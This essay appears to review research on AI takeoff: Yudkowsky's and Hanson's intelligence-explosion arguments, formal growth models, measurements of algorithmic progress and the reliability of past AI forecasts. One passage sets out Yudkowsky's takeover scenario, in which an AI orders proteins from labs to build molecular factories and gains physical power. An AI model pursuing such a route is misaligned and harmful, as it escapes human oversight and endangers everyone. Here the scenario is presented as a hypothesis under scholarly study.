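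The best objection to continued improvement is that humans may owe their success to a change that can happen only once. Humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees didn't partly because each human is cleverer, but also because there are far more humans and they can pass on knowledge through speech and writing. If language made most of the difference, an AI that already has language can't gain as much again by becoming somewhat smarter. Yudkowsky replied that people may be only just past this threshold, since an AI could copy whole skills from one machine to another instead of describing them in words. He also doubted that a species as young as ours had already crossed every important threshold. That doubt is reasonable, but he admitted that past growth could hardly confirm or refute it.

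Yudkowsky cited chess as evidence that software could improve quickly without new hardware. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 at 2.4 billion. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95 per cent. However, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is easier to tell whether a change has improved a chess program than whether it has improved a general AI.

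Yudkowsky pointed out that a neuron fires only about a hundred times a second, so a thought lasting one second can contain at most about a hundred sequential steps. A computer of 2013 could carry out around 10^14 sequential steps in a day. A fast thinker would still have to wait for experiments, and Yudkowsky agreed that this would limit progress in astronomy and particle physics. Astronomers whose brains ran twice as fast would still have to wait for time on the telescope. But he observed that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that people hold up the work more than equipment does. An AI could also work on building faster instruments. That would take time too, and he accepted that it might delay growth, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile.

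An AI must also compete with billions of people. Yudkowsky estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^26 operations per second, but thought that very little of this goes to any one research problem. Most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, duplicate each other's work and spend years learning what others already know. His example was a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov won against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions during the game, which greatly weakens the example.

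Yudkowsky liked to test such claims by asking why humans don't already have the ability that AIs are supposed to gain, a question he credited to Hanson. Civilisation can't devote all its effort to AI research because people have to grow food and earn a living, so perhaps an AI would also have to spend most of its time supporting itself. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could earn money with a small part of its computing power. Hanson's method then suggests that many other AIs would bid for the same jobs and drive down the pay. Yudkowsky replied that one AI would be well ahead of the others, but he and Hanson disagreed about that.

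The step from intelligence to physical power was the most speculative. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI works out how to predict protein shapes, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. He wrote that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, and no such factories have followed. AlphaFold can't plan a new technology as his imagined AI could, but its success suggests that structure prediction was a smaller part of the difficulty than he thought.

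### One AI or many

Even very high returns would not by themselves put one AI in charge. Poorer countries often grow faster than the countries that know most, even though a lead in knowledge should widen if knowledge feeds on itself. Yudkowsky's example was China, which grew at about 8 per cent a year while Australia grew at 3, because China could cheaply adopt what others had already discovered. By contrast, our ancestors kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not spread to another species.

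Whether AI will resemble countries or species depends partly on how easily one system can use another's improvements. Hanson expected successful methods to replace the many incompatible designs of the time. AIs could then trade improvements, and would gain more by selling an innovation than by hiding it. Yudkowsky found this argument fairly persuasive. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share code, and he came to think Hanson's outcome "not completely unthinkable".

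Yudkowsky still expected a single winner, because he thought that sufficiently high returns would outweigh everything else. A rival eight days behind has lost if the leading project can go from ordinary to overwhelming ability in a week, but is in a good position if the process takes ten years. His view on whether there would be one AI or many therefore depended on his view of k, and Hanson could reject both together.

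Hanson's outcome might not be good for people. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs might trade improvements with each other while human brains, which can't install them, fell behind.

### Three steps towards a formal model

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to write these arguments as equations, so that anyone could see what they implied without having to trust the person making them. He suggested doing this in three steps.

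Researchers would begin with one person's view at a time, stating what that person thinks an AI invests, what it gets back, and which historical facts count against the alternatives. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to fizzle out might claim that better minds always need exponentially more hardware. The curve for that claim might imply that our ancestors' brains had to grow a hundredfold, and that person would have to explain why they grew only fourfold.

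The next step was to build a common model from which researchers could assemble each of these views. They could then tabulate which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which facts count against each assumption, though this would not yet establish who was right.

The last and hardest step was to estimate what people should believe. Researchers would start with a wide range of possible growth curves, give more weight to simple ones, and use Bayes' rule to adjust the weights based on how well each curve fit history. The weighted curves would then give a probability for each outcome. Yudkowsky expected only a few crude answers, mostly yes or no. He also warned that economists still argue about inflation after decades of building such models.

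Yudkowsky thought some questions deserved this effort more than others, because better answers seemed possible and would change what people did. One was whether an AI less intelligent than a human could start an intelligence explosion. He guessed that starting one would take much more than an improved version of existing optimisation programs, but much less than a fast copy of von Neumann. Another was how quickly AI would be improving as it reached the human level, which affects whether the world would have time to react. He also wanted to know whether early growth would be smooth or jerky, since slow growth is somewhat reassuring only if it is smooth.

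The date of human-level AI was not on this list. Everyone at MIRI wanted to know it, but Yudkowsky doubted that a model would help much in predicting it, because it depends on too many unknowns. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated how much computing power would equal a human brain. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, earlier than he had predicted, but this did not produce human-level AI. Yudkowsky and Shulman both gave very wide ranges for the date, and their median estimates differed by 45 years.

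Grace, who helped with research for the report, objected to this kind of pessimism. Even if nobody can know all the causes of an event, something observable may still be correlated with it. Yudkowsky called this a fair point. The objection leaves room for people with no theory of intelligence to make forecasts from surveys or hardware trends.

### What became of the research programme

In its announcement, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, MIRI presented the subject of the 93-page report as one of the open problems in its research programme and invited people to apply to join a private mailing list for technical discussion. Yudkowsky thought all three steps would take at least a doctoral thesis, and perhaps a team with serious funding. He wanted people who knew mathematical economics and statistics and could resist adjusting a model to get the answer they preferred. MIRI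 soon commissioned Grace's report on algorithms to supply some of the missing data.

Researchers have since carried out part of the programme, mostly outside MIRI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", but traces the economic literature on it to a 2017 paper by Aghion and others on automation and growth, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave a motive for the work that is close to MIRI's. METR wants to forecast AI capabilities in order to assess their risks, so it needs to know whether progress will accelerate.

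Cunningham and colleagues build their models from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability, and let C be the ability of the resulting AI. Progress in algorithms then accelerates without any more people or chips if

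(effect of A on new progress) + (effect of C on new progress × effect of A on C) > 1,

where each effect is an elasticity. The first term covers how past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The second covers better algorithms producing better AI, which in turn helps to improve the algorithms.

Suppose the first term is 0.2, a 1 per cent better AI speeds up progress by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent better algorithms make the AI 1 per cent better. The sum is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, so algorithms keep improving but at a falling percentage rate. If the AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.5 increases to 0.9, the sum is 1.1 and the rate rises. A sum of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth. Exponential growth is enough to pass Yudkowsky's threshold of k = 1, so this one is stricter.

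In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson studied a narrower case, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves through better software alone while the supply of chips stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Eth and Davidson's historical estimates suggest software progress does not accelerate without an additional feedback loop, such as AI doing the research.

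The strength of that loop would depend on the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If AI did all the research, and its useful effort rose in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, progress would accelerate whenever this return exceeded 1. Published estimates of the growth in efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training small models, to tenfold for the whole process. If research effort triples each year, the return is about 0.4 on the lowest estimate and about 2.1 on the highest, so the choice of estimate can determine whether the forecast is for acceleration.

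Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak in current AI to sustain acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and calculate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. An increase of 15 per cent per point compounds to a fourfold gain in productivity over ten points, compared with a 2.4-fold gain at 9 per cent. They call this a rough calculation and think the actual figure has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. AI can also advance quickly below the threshold, because companies keep adding staff and chips.

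*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writes over 90 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that the share of the company's AI research and development led by AI rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent between February and August 2026. These figures come from Anthropic and measure how much of the work AI does, but not how much faster the next system arrives as a result. If people still have to choose the experiments, or experiments have to wait for chips, automating the rest may speed up progress only a little.

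A test by METR came closer to measuring returns. It was based on a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 successive improvements, training had become 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain had taken people about 16 hours of work. METR then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The record was already highly optimised, and so hard to improve, and newer models may do better.

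Cunningham and colleagues also show how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose that training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for that process to zero, the total only halves. Progress would be very fast for a time and then depend on the other process. This makes the worry about one-time gains more exact, and it means that a measured acceleration would not prove that an explosion had begun.

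These models achieve much of what Yudkowsky wanted from his first two steps. They state their assumptions openly and let researchers compare a world limited by chips with one limited by people or data. The third step remains undone. Cunningham and colleagues offer a threshold and a tentative estimate, not a probability for each possible outcome. They also rely on recent data about AI development, while Yudkowsky hoped to combine evidence from evolution, economic growth and computing in one model.

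The newer approach has the advantage of using quantities that people can measure, as Hanson had asked, although AI companies hold most of the data. Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone would find strong evidence on how researchers compare in value with computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how far one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the results as inconclusive, ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found no public data on the last of these.

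## Measuring how fast algorithms improve: Grace's 2013 report and its successors

Yudkowsky needed figures for how quickly software improves when people work on it, to test his ideas about an intelligence explosion. MIRI commissioned Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow, to collect some. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered records for logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulation, planning problems and machine learning. She was looking for algorithmic progress, which MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* defines as better performance from a fixed amount of computing hardware.

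Grace thought that if algorithms reliably became twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. She knew this estimate was crude, since machines might do the research faster than people, and she called the report "a collection of first glances".

### Separating better software from faster machines

A chess program from 2007 beats one from 1985 partly because it runs on a faster computer. The best way to remove this advantage is to run both programs on the same machine, but old programs are often hard to find or run. Where Grace had no such test, she estimated what faster hardware would have added to an unchanged program and subtracted it:

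algorithmic gain = total gain − gain expected from faster hardware.

The answer is only as good as the estimate of what faster hardware does, and in chess the estimates differed widely.

The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year between 1985 and 2007. Elo is the standard rating system for chess players, and a 50-point lead gives an expected score of about 57 per cent. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, programs gained about 75 points per doubling. To measure how much better algorithms contributed, we need to know how many of those 75 points an unchanged program would have gained from the doubling alone.

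In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other that differed only in how many moves ahead they searched. Each extra move added about 200 rating points and required about six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 77 points. At that rate, faster hardware would explain all of the improvement in chess programs and better software none of it, which Grace found implausible. Thompson had also found that the gains shrank above 2,000 points, roughly where the best programs stood in 1980.

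Computer chess enthusiasts estimate that doubling processor speed adds 60 points, leaving 15 of the 75 for software. A third estimate comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which changed its test machines in 2008 and saw ratings rise by 120 points on average. A new operating system accounted for about 30 of these points, and four times as many processor cores accounted for 60 to 120. That leaves at most 30 points for the doubled processor speed, so at least 45 of the 75 came from software.

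Hardware could therefore account for anything from almost none to all of the progress. Grace wrote that the evidence was "consistent with" about half, which is a sensible middle value that the data didn't establish.

On equal hardware, the best program of 2006 was 256 points behind the best of 2013, so software alone had added about 37 points a year. But nearly all of this gain came in one jump around 2008, when a program called Deep Rybka 3 appeared. The Swedish association added that program to its list at the same time as its new machines, so the jump in its records has two causes. On another list, all the top programs lost about 200 points at once in 2012, presumably because the organisers had changed their method.

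### Results in the other domains

Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades, where a stone is one extra piece that the weaker player places on the board at the start. A program with twice the computing power typically beat an otherwise identical copy about 65 per cent of the time, though further doublings helped less. Grace again attributed about half the progress to hardware.

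Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of finding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Grace used results from the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. She divided each problem's new solving time by its old one and averaged the ratios, because the hardest problems took about a million times longer than the easiest and would have dominated a sum of the times.

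For 189 problems taken from industry or written by hand, the ratio of new to old solving time averaged 0.65 after two years, equivalent to about 19 per cent less time each year. On randomly generated problems, the improvement was 12 or 29 per cent a year, depending on whether she compared the easier or the harder ones. These figures are mostly higher than the 5 to 15 per cent in her summary. Results also varied widely between problems. Some took almost as long as before, others took a tiny fraction of the time, and a few took longer.

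Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities have to be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Testers ran the 1991 to 2007 versions of CPLEX, a commercial program, on 1,852 problems, apparently using the same hardware. The program's speed roughly doubled every year.

The evidence on physics was weaker. Grace relied mainly on a 2004 report that argued for more large-scale simulation, so its authors had a reason to choose impressive examples. In its magnetic fusion simulations, software had contributed about as much as hardware. The factoring record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, but the processor time used for each record had also grown about 10,000-fold since 1990. Grace could not say how much of this progress came from better algorithms.

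Progress in machine learning seemed to be slowing. Programs that analyse the grammar of sentences improved from 60–77 per cent accuracy in 1989 to 90 per cent in 1992, but had reached only 93.2 per cent by 2008. Grace pointed out that whether this is a slowdown depends on the measure. The gain after 1992 was small in percentage points, but it removed about a third of the remaining errors.

One exception came in October 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and his students won an image recognition contest with an error rate of 15 per cent, while everyone else was at about 25. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the method they used, called it old in an email that Grace quotes. He credited a very efficient implementation on graphics processors, which let the team train on a large dataset and try many variations. It is hard to say whether that was progress in algorithms or in hardware.

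### What "50 to 100 per cent as large" means

Grace concluded that better algorithms had improved performance 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware had on the same tasks over the same period. If the two together account for all the progress, algorithms were responsible for between a third and a half of it.

Speed gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so they have to be compared by counting doublings. If hardware becomes 1,000 times faster in 15 years, its speed has doubled ten times. An algorithmic gain half as large is five doublings, which makes the program another 32 times faster, and an equally large gain makes it another 1,000 times faster. The algorithmic gain was larger still for one production-planning problem. Over 15 years, faster processors sped up its solution about 1,000-fold, and better algorithms sped it up about 43,000-fold, or more than 15 doublings.

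The result does not show how much work the gains took. Yudkowsky's theory was about how much an AI gains from the effort it puts in, so Grace would ideally have measured how much improvement a year of one person's work produces. She had almost no data on this. Even for a chess program with a single author, she could not tell how many hours the author worked or how many of the ideas came from other people.

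### Smooth progress and the speed of takeoff

Grace also found that progress in most of these fields was fairly smooth over periods of several years. This is some evidence against a takeoff in which one team has a single brilliant idea and gets far ahead of everyone else. If ideas like that were common, the records should contain more jumps like the one in chess.

Smooth progress can still be fast. A program that doubles in speed every month improves smoothly, and after a year it is 4,096 times faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI progress could accelerate dangerously without any discontinuous jump in ability. Grace's curves also come from a time when people did the research, so Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law applies to them too. And because most of her data points are a year or two apart, they could not show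 a lead of only a few months, which might be enough in a fast takeoff.

### Hanson's explanation

Robin Hanson saw an early draft of Grace's report and was struck by how similar the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress were. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a 2013 post on Overcoming Bias, he called the similarity a coincidence that "cries out for explanation". Huge companies make computer chips through closely coordinated research, while many small groups of programmers improve algorithms by copying and adapting each other's work. He saw no obvious reason for both to progress at nearly the same remarkable speed.

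Hanson thought the most plausible explanation was that progress in hardware drives progress in algorithms. Programmers may always have ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to try them, so faster machines let them test more ideas and find more that work. If so, algorithms will improve more slowly when hardware does, and governments should subsidise hardware research, because better algorithms will follow anyway. Hanson also concluded that self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains, since an AI that could only rewrite its own code would soon run out of improvements it could test.

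He later added another possibility, that people may already know better algorithms that are useful only on bigger machines. Suppose one algorithm needs n² steps for a problem of size n, and another needs 1,000n. At n = 100, the first takes 10,000 steps and the second takes 100,000. At n = 10,000, the first takes 100 million and the second takes 10 million. Users will switch when their computers can handle large problems, and the switch will look like algorithmic progress even if the second algorithm is decades old.

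There is now some evidence for this in AI. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which most of the innovations tested produced small savings in computing power that did not change with scale. Most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, came from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* makes a similar point about DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million processor hours, compared with 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek benefited most from innovations that work best at large scale. Subtracting hardware's contribution, as Grace did, is then somewhat arbitrary, because part of the gain requires both the new algorithm and the bigger machine.

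### Easily measured problems and general AI

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* thought its domains were mostly those with the easiest data to obtain, "so as to start under the streetlight". Other domains would have given different results. Web browsers ran one JavaScript test 134 times faster in 2012 than in 2002 on the same computer, whereas file compression can't improve that much because there is a mathematical limit to how small a file can get. Grace herself had warned that fast progress attracts attention and that easily measured qualities probably improve faster than others. She trusted competitions more than examples picked afterwards, which is a reason to give her SAT figures more weight than those for physics or mixed integer programming.

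Even a perfect sample of algorithms might be a poor guide to general AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, faced this problem when she forecast AI timelines in 2020. Paul Christiano thought progress in Grace's six domains was consistent with the computation needed for a fixed task halving every 13 to 36 months. Cotra suspected this was too fast for AI that could transform the economy. Researchers can work directly on a narrow problem with a clear test, but they could not yet measure how much computation transformative AI would need or work directly on reducing it. Cotra assumed a halving time of about two and a half years.

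A commenter on Cotra's *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, raised a different worry, that hundreds of researchers in fields like SAT refine solutions to very specific problems, while general AI may depend more on a few people finding simple new designs. Hinton's win in 2012 fits that description quite well, and it started the rapid progress in machine learning. Grace's data were therefore least informative about machine learning, the field that turned out to matter most. Her later project, AI Impacts, repeated the 50 to 100 per cent estimate "with low confidence" in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) and noted that machine learning had sped up since 2013.

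### A survey of 113 kinds of algorithm

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, dealt with the problem of selection by taking every important type of algorithm they could find in 57 textbooks. This gave them 113 families, each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem exactly. They then used more than 1,137 research papers to trace when researchers found methods that need fewer steps on large problems.

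The size of such an improvement depends on the size of the problem. If a new method reduces the number of steps from n² to n log₂ n, it is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million. For problems with a thousand items, 18 per cent of algorithm families improved faster than hardware, compared with 30 per cent for a million and 43 per cent for a billion. Nearly half the families hardly improved, and 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year.

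This variation makes the coincidence that Hanson wanted to explain less striking. Algorithms do not generally improve as fast as hardware, so the similar rates Grace found may be partly due to which problems people had chosen to track.

Sherry and Thompson also found that progress came in large, infrequent jumps, whereas Grace had mostly found smooth curves. This is partly because they counted only new algorithms with a better mathematical guarantee, while Grace measured how well programs performed in practice, which includes many small refinements. Sherry and Thompson also left out approximate algorithms, and therefore most of machine learning.

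### Two estimates from December 2025

Measurements of AI itself have since largely replaced such comparisons. Researchers pick a level of ability and measure how much the computing power needed to train a model to that level has fallen. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found that matching the network with which Hinton's team had won in 2012 took 44 times less computing power by 2019, halving about every 16 months. A later study of pre-training up to 2023 estimated that the computing power needed for language models fell about threefold a year.

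The research organisation Epoch AI produced a new estimate in December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 tests into one ability score for each model. They assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's ability, F is the compute used to train it, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of its algorithms. Models from the same family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute, so the differences in their scores give an estimate of k. Anything that a newer model achieves beyond what its compute predicts then counts as a higher b.

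The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

This figure is very uncertain because it depends on twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold annual reduction, and Llama 3.1 implies about a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. Ho and colleagues also assumed that better algorithms help equally at every scale, but the experiments on scale-dependent innovations contradict this.

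Their results also allow a rough comparison with Grace's. The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms could account for about 0.3 of those points at fixed compute. Algorithms would then have contributed slightly more than compute, although the plausible range for their contribution is 0.1 to 0.5 points. Compute here also includes the effect of companies spending more on training, while Grace was thinking of better hardware.

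In the same month, Aaron Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He took 13 score levels on an index that averages ten tests. For each level, he identified the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. Where there were enough of these models, he fitted a line through them. The weighted average of the slopes implied that the compute needed fell 57-fold each year, which he rounded to 60, and the median implied 16-fold. His best guess, after considering other studies, was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

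Much of the difference between 6 and 60 comes from the researchers' different aims. Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute developers need to reproduce an ability that some model already has. Ho and colleagues were mainly interested in progress at the frontier, where better algorithms help produce abilities that no model has yet.

Catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier for several reasons, including distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Suppose a company trains the best model in the world with 1,000 units of compute, and a year later a rival matches it with 50, partly through distillation. That is twentyfold catch-up progress. The first company has no better model to learn from, and its new algorithms may make 1,000 units as useful as 6,000 were a year earlier, which is only sixfold progress at the frontier. Ho and colleagues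 left out models known to be distilled, while Scher kept them because developers who are catching up will use whatever models exist.

Catch-up progress matters most to anyone trying to control who can build a dangerous model. An intelligence explosion depends more on progress at the frontier, because an AI that is ahead of the others has nobody to copy. Scher's figure is therefore poor evidence of how fast such an AI would improve itself.

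Scher's estimates also vary widely. The annual reduction in compute was about twofold at one capability level and 30,000-fold at another. The larger figure used xAI's Grok 3 as the starting point and compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a week later and had probably needed far less compute. Scher acknowledged that nobody had made that much algorithmic progress in a week.

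Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had worked on Epoch's paper, argued that wasteful models like Grok 3 produced most of the result. Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B and got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. Shah accepted that he was wrong about this, but still thought the wide spread made the method unreliable. Scher replied that even the low end of the spread was generally above the threefold annual reduction he had previously believed in. Shah also suspected that developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. Recent "reasoning" models are a further problem because they use more compute when answering, and a count of training compute leaves this out.

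A simpler check supports neither high figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author doubts claims of exponential gains, reports that a small program called nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 at one six-hundredth of the training cost. That is a reduction of about 2.5-fold a year over about seven years, and part of it comes from cheaper hardware. But GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and if the most valuable innovations work best at scale, a small model would miss most of their benefit.

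Scher and Shah disagreed less about the following year. As of September 2025, the least compute used to train a model that scored 65 on Scher's index was 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher predicted that this would fall to about 1.9 × 10²³ by September 2026, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, a nearly 13-fold reduction. Scher expected the tests in the index to change over time, so a fair check of the predictions requires scoring the new models on the 2025 version.

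## Checking old predictions of human-level AI

Scher and Shah could find out within a year whose prediction was better, but people who predict human-level AI may have to wait decades, so MIRI turned to predictions others had already made. Two of its researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used these 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* to find out how far to trust such dates.

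### Turning 95 statements into dates

Forecasters had stated their predictions in many different forms, so Armstrong converted each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year itself if someone gave it a 50 per cent chance, and the median expert's answer for a group of experts. Some people had predicted only a partial AI, or a superintelligent one. He did not adjust these dates, because the list contained about as many predictions of one kind as of the other.

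This required some guesswork. "Within 100 years" could be a deadline or a range with its midpoint 50 years away. People who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably don't disagree by half a century, but Armstrong's rule could make it look as if they did. Collectors of predictions still have this problem. One commenter on a recent list, jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, complained about a prediction that seemed to mean discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by early 2027. The prediction was only that AI could do tasks that take a Nobel laureate hours or days.

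The dates in the 2012 study varied enormously, and experts' predictions were commonly 50 years apart. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that expert judgement is most reliable when similar problems recur and people quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody had built a human-level AI. Many forecasters also assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. That makes sense if AI needs only more "grind", meaning hard work and money, because people are fairly good at scheduling such work. The assumption fails if AI also needs new ideas, and forecasters often gave no argument against that possibility.

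Armstrong and Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law, the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala found a cluster of predictions that placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. It included 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts and 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts added nothing to AI forecasting, and that everybody should be much less certain about dates.

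The comparison with past failures is weaker than it looks. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so the failures leave out longer-range predictions, such as one made in 1970 for 2070. And because human-level AI had not arrived, every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, no matter how good its reasoning was.

### The misread column

The comparison between experts and other people had a worse problem. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. Its "expert authority" column recorded whether a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. That label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

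As a result, an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on what researchers had told him could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and at least three others appeared in both groups. Grace saw only about ten obviously doubtful labels, but these were enough for her to give the finding little weight.

These data therefore give little support to the result MIRI had announced in December 2012, that experts predict much like everyone else, but they don't show that experts predict better either. The psychological reasons for distrusting experts on this subject don't depend on the spreadsheet, so the mistake doesn't affect them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) instead examines five well-known cases individually, including Kurzweil's forecasts and the philosopher Hubert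 Dreyfus's criticism of AI.

Grace found the error after working on the same data for AI Impacts. In May 2015 the project published a corrected version, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and the results of large surveys that the original list had counted as single predictions. With a few additions, it contained 65 predictions.

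AI Impacts replaced Armstrong's single year with two: the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the latest year by which it implied that AI was less likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "there will be no AI by 2080" gives only the second. The median was 2037 for the first and 2033 for the second. Armstrong's method gave a median of 2030 both before and after the corrections, so the choice of method affected the median more than removing bad entries did.

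### Why AGI researchers expected AI sooner

AI Impacts also sorted the forecasters by profession. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for the 13 from AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 from other AI researchers. The median was about 2030 for the six from futurists and 2101 for the six from everyone else. According to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AGI researchers and other AI researchers differed by about five years at the optimistic end of each group and by about 60 at the pessimistic end.

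AGI researchers may have predicted human-level AI earlier than the others because they knew something the others did not. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* offers another partial explanation, which is that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to try to build it.

For example, in a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, everyone knows the same amount about AI, but they make different guesses about when human-level AI will arrive. A quarter of those who expect it in 20 years become AI researchers, compared with one in twenty of those who expect it in 100 years. The most optimistic researchers are also the most likely to specialise in AGI and to publish a date.

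| Expected wait (invented figures) | Everyone | AI researchers | AGI specialists among them | AI researchers who publish a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 200 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 years | 200 | 40 | 8 | 12 |
| 60 years | 200 | 30 | 3 | 6 |
| 80 years | 200 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 years | 200 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Median wait | 60 years | 40 years | 20 years | 20 years |

Someone who collected the published dates would conclude that experts expect AI in 20 years, but the median person, who is just as well informed, expects it in 60. Nobody in the example is dishonest or careless. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an online essay, similarly notes that if perfectly rational people happen to see different evidence and choose their field because of it, the experts in each field will still be a biased sample.

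People also have reasons to publish early dates more often than late ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that someone who expects AI in ten years has more to worry and write about than someone who expects it in a hundred. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century, the five who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The other five will probably leave it out, so readers won't learn what they predicted.

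The compilers of the original list had added to this bias. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had bet on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The list counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. It also contained several predictions of exactly 70 years, apparently because somebody had asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never, and the compilers had kept only the "within 70 years" answers. A question about 40 years would have put predictions of 40 years on the list instead.

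AI Impacts tried to estimate the size of these effects. Surveys reach people who would not otherwise have published a date, and the surveys' median dates were, very roughly, less than a decade later than those in similar people's public statements. Selection into the field could matter more. AI Impacts thought it could account for at most the whole gap between the groups, which is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers and several more between AI researchers and everyone else. But the selection effect would be larger than the gap if working on AGI also teaches people how hard it is, because that knowledge would push their dates later and offset part of the effect.

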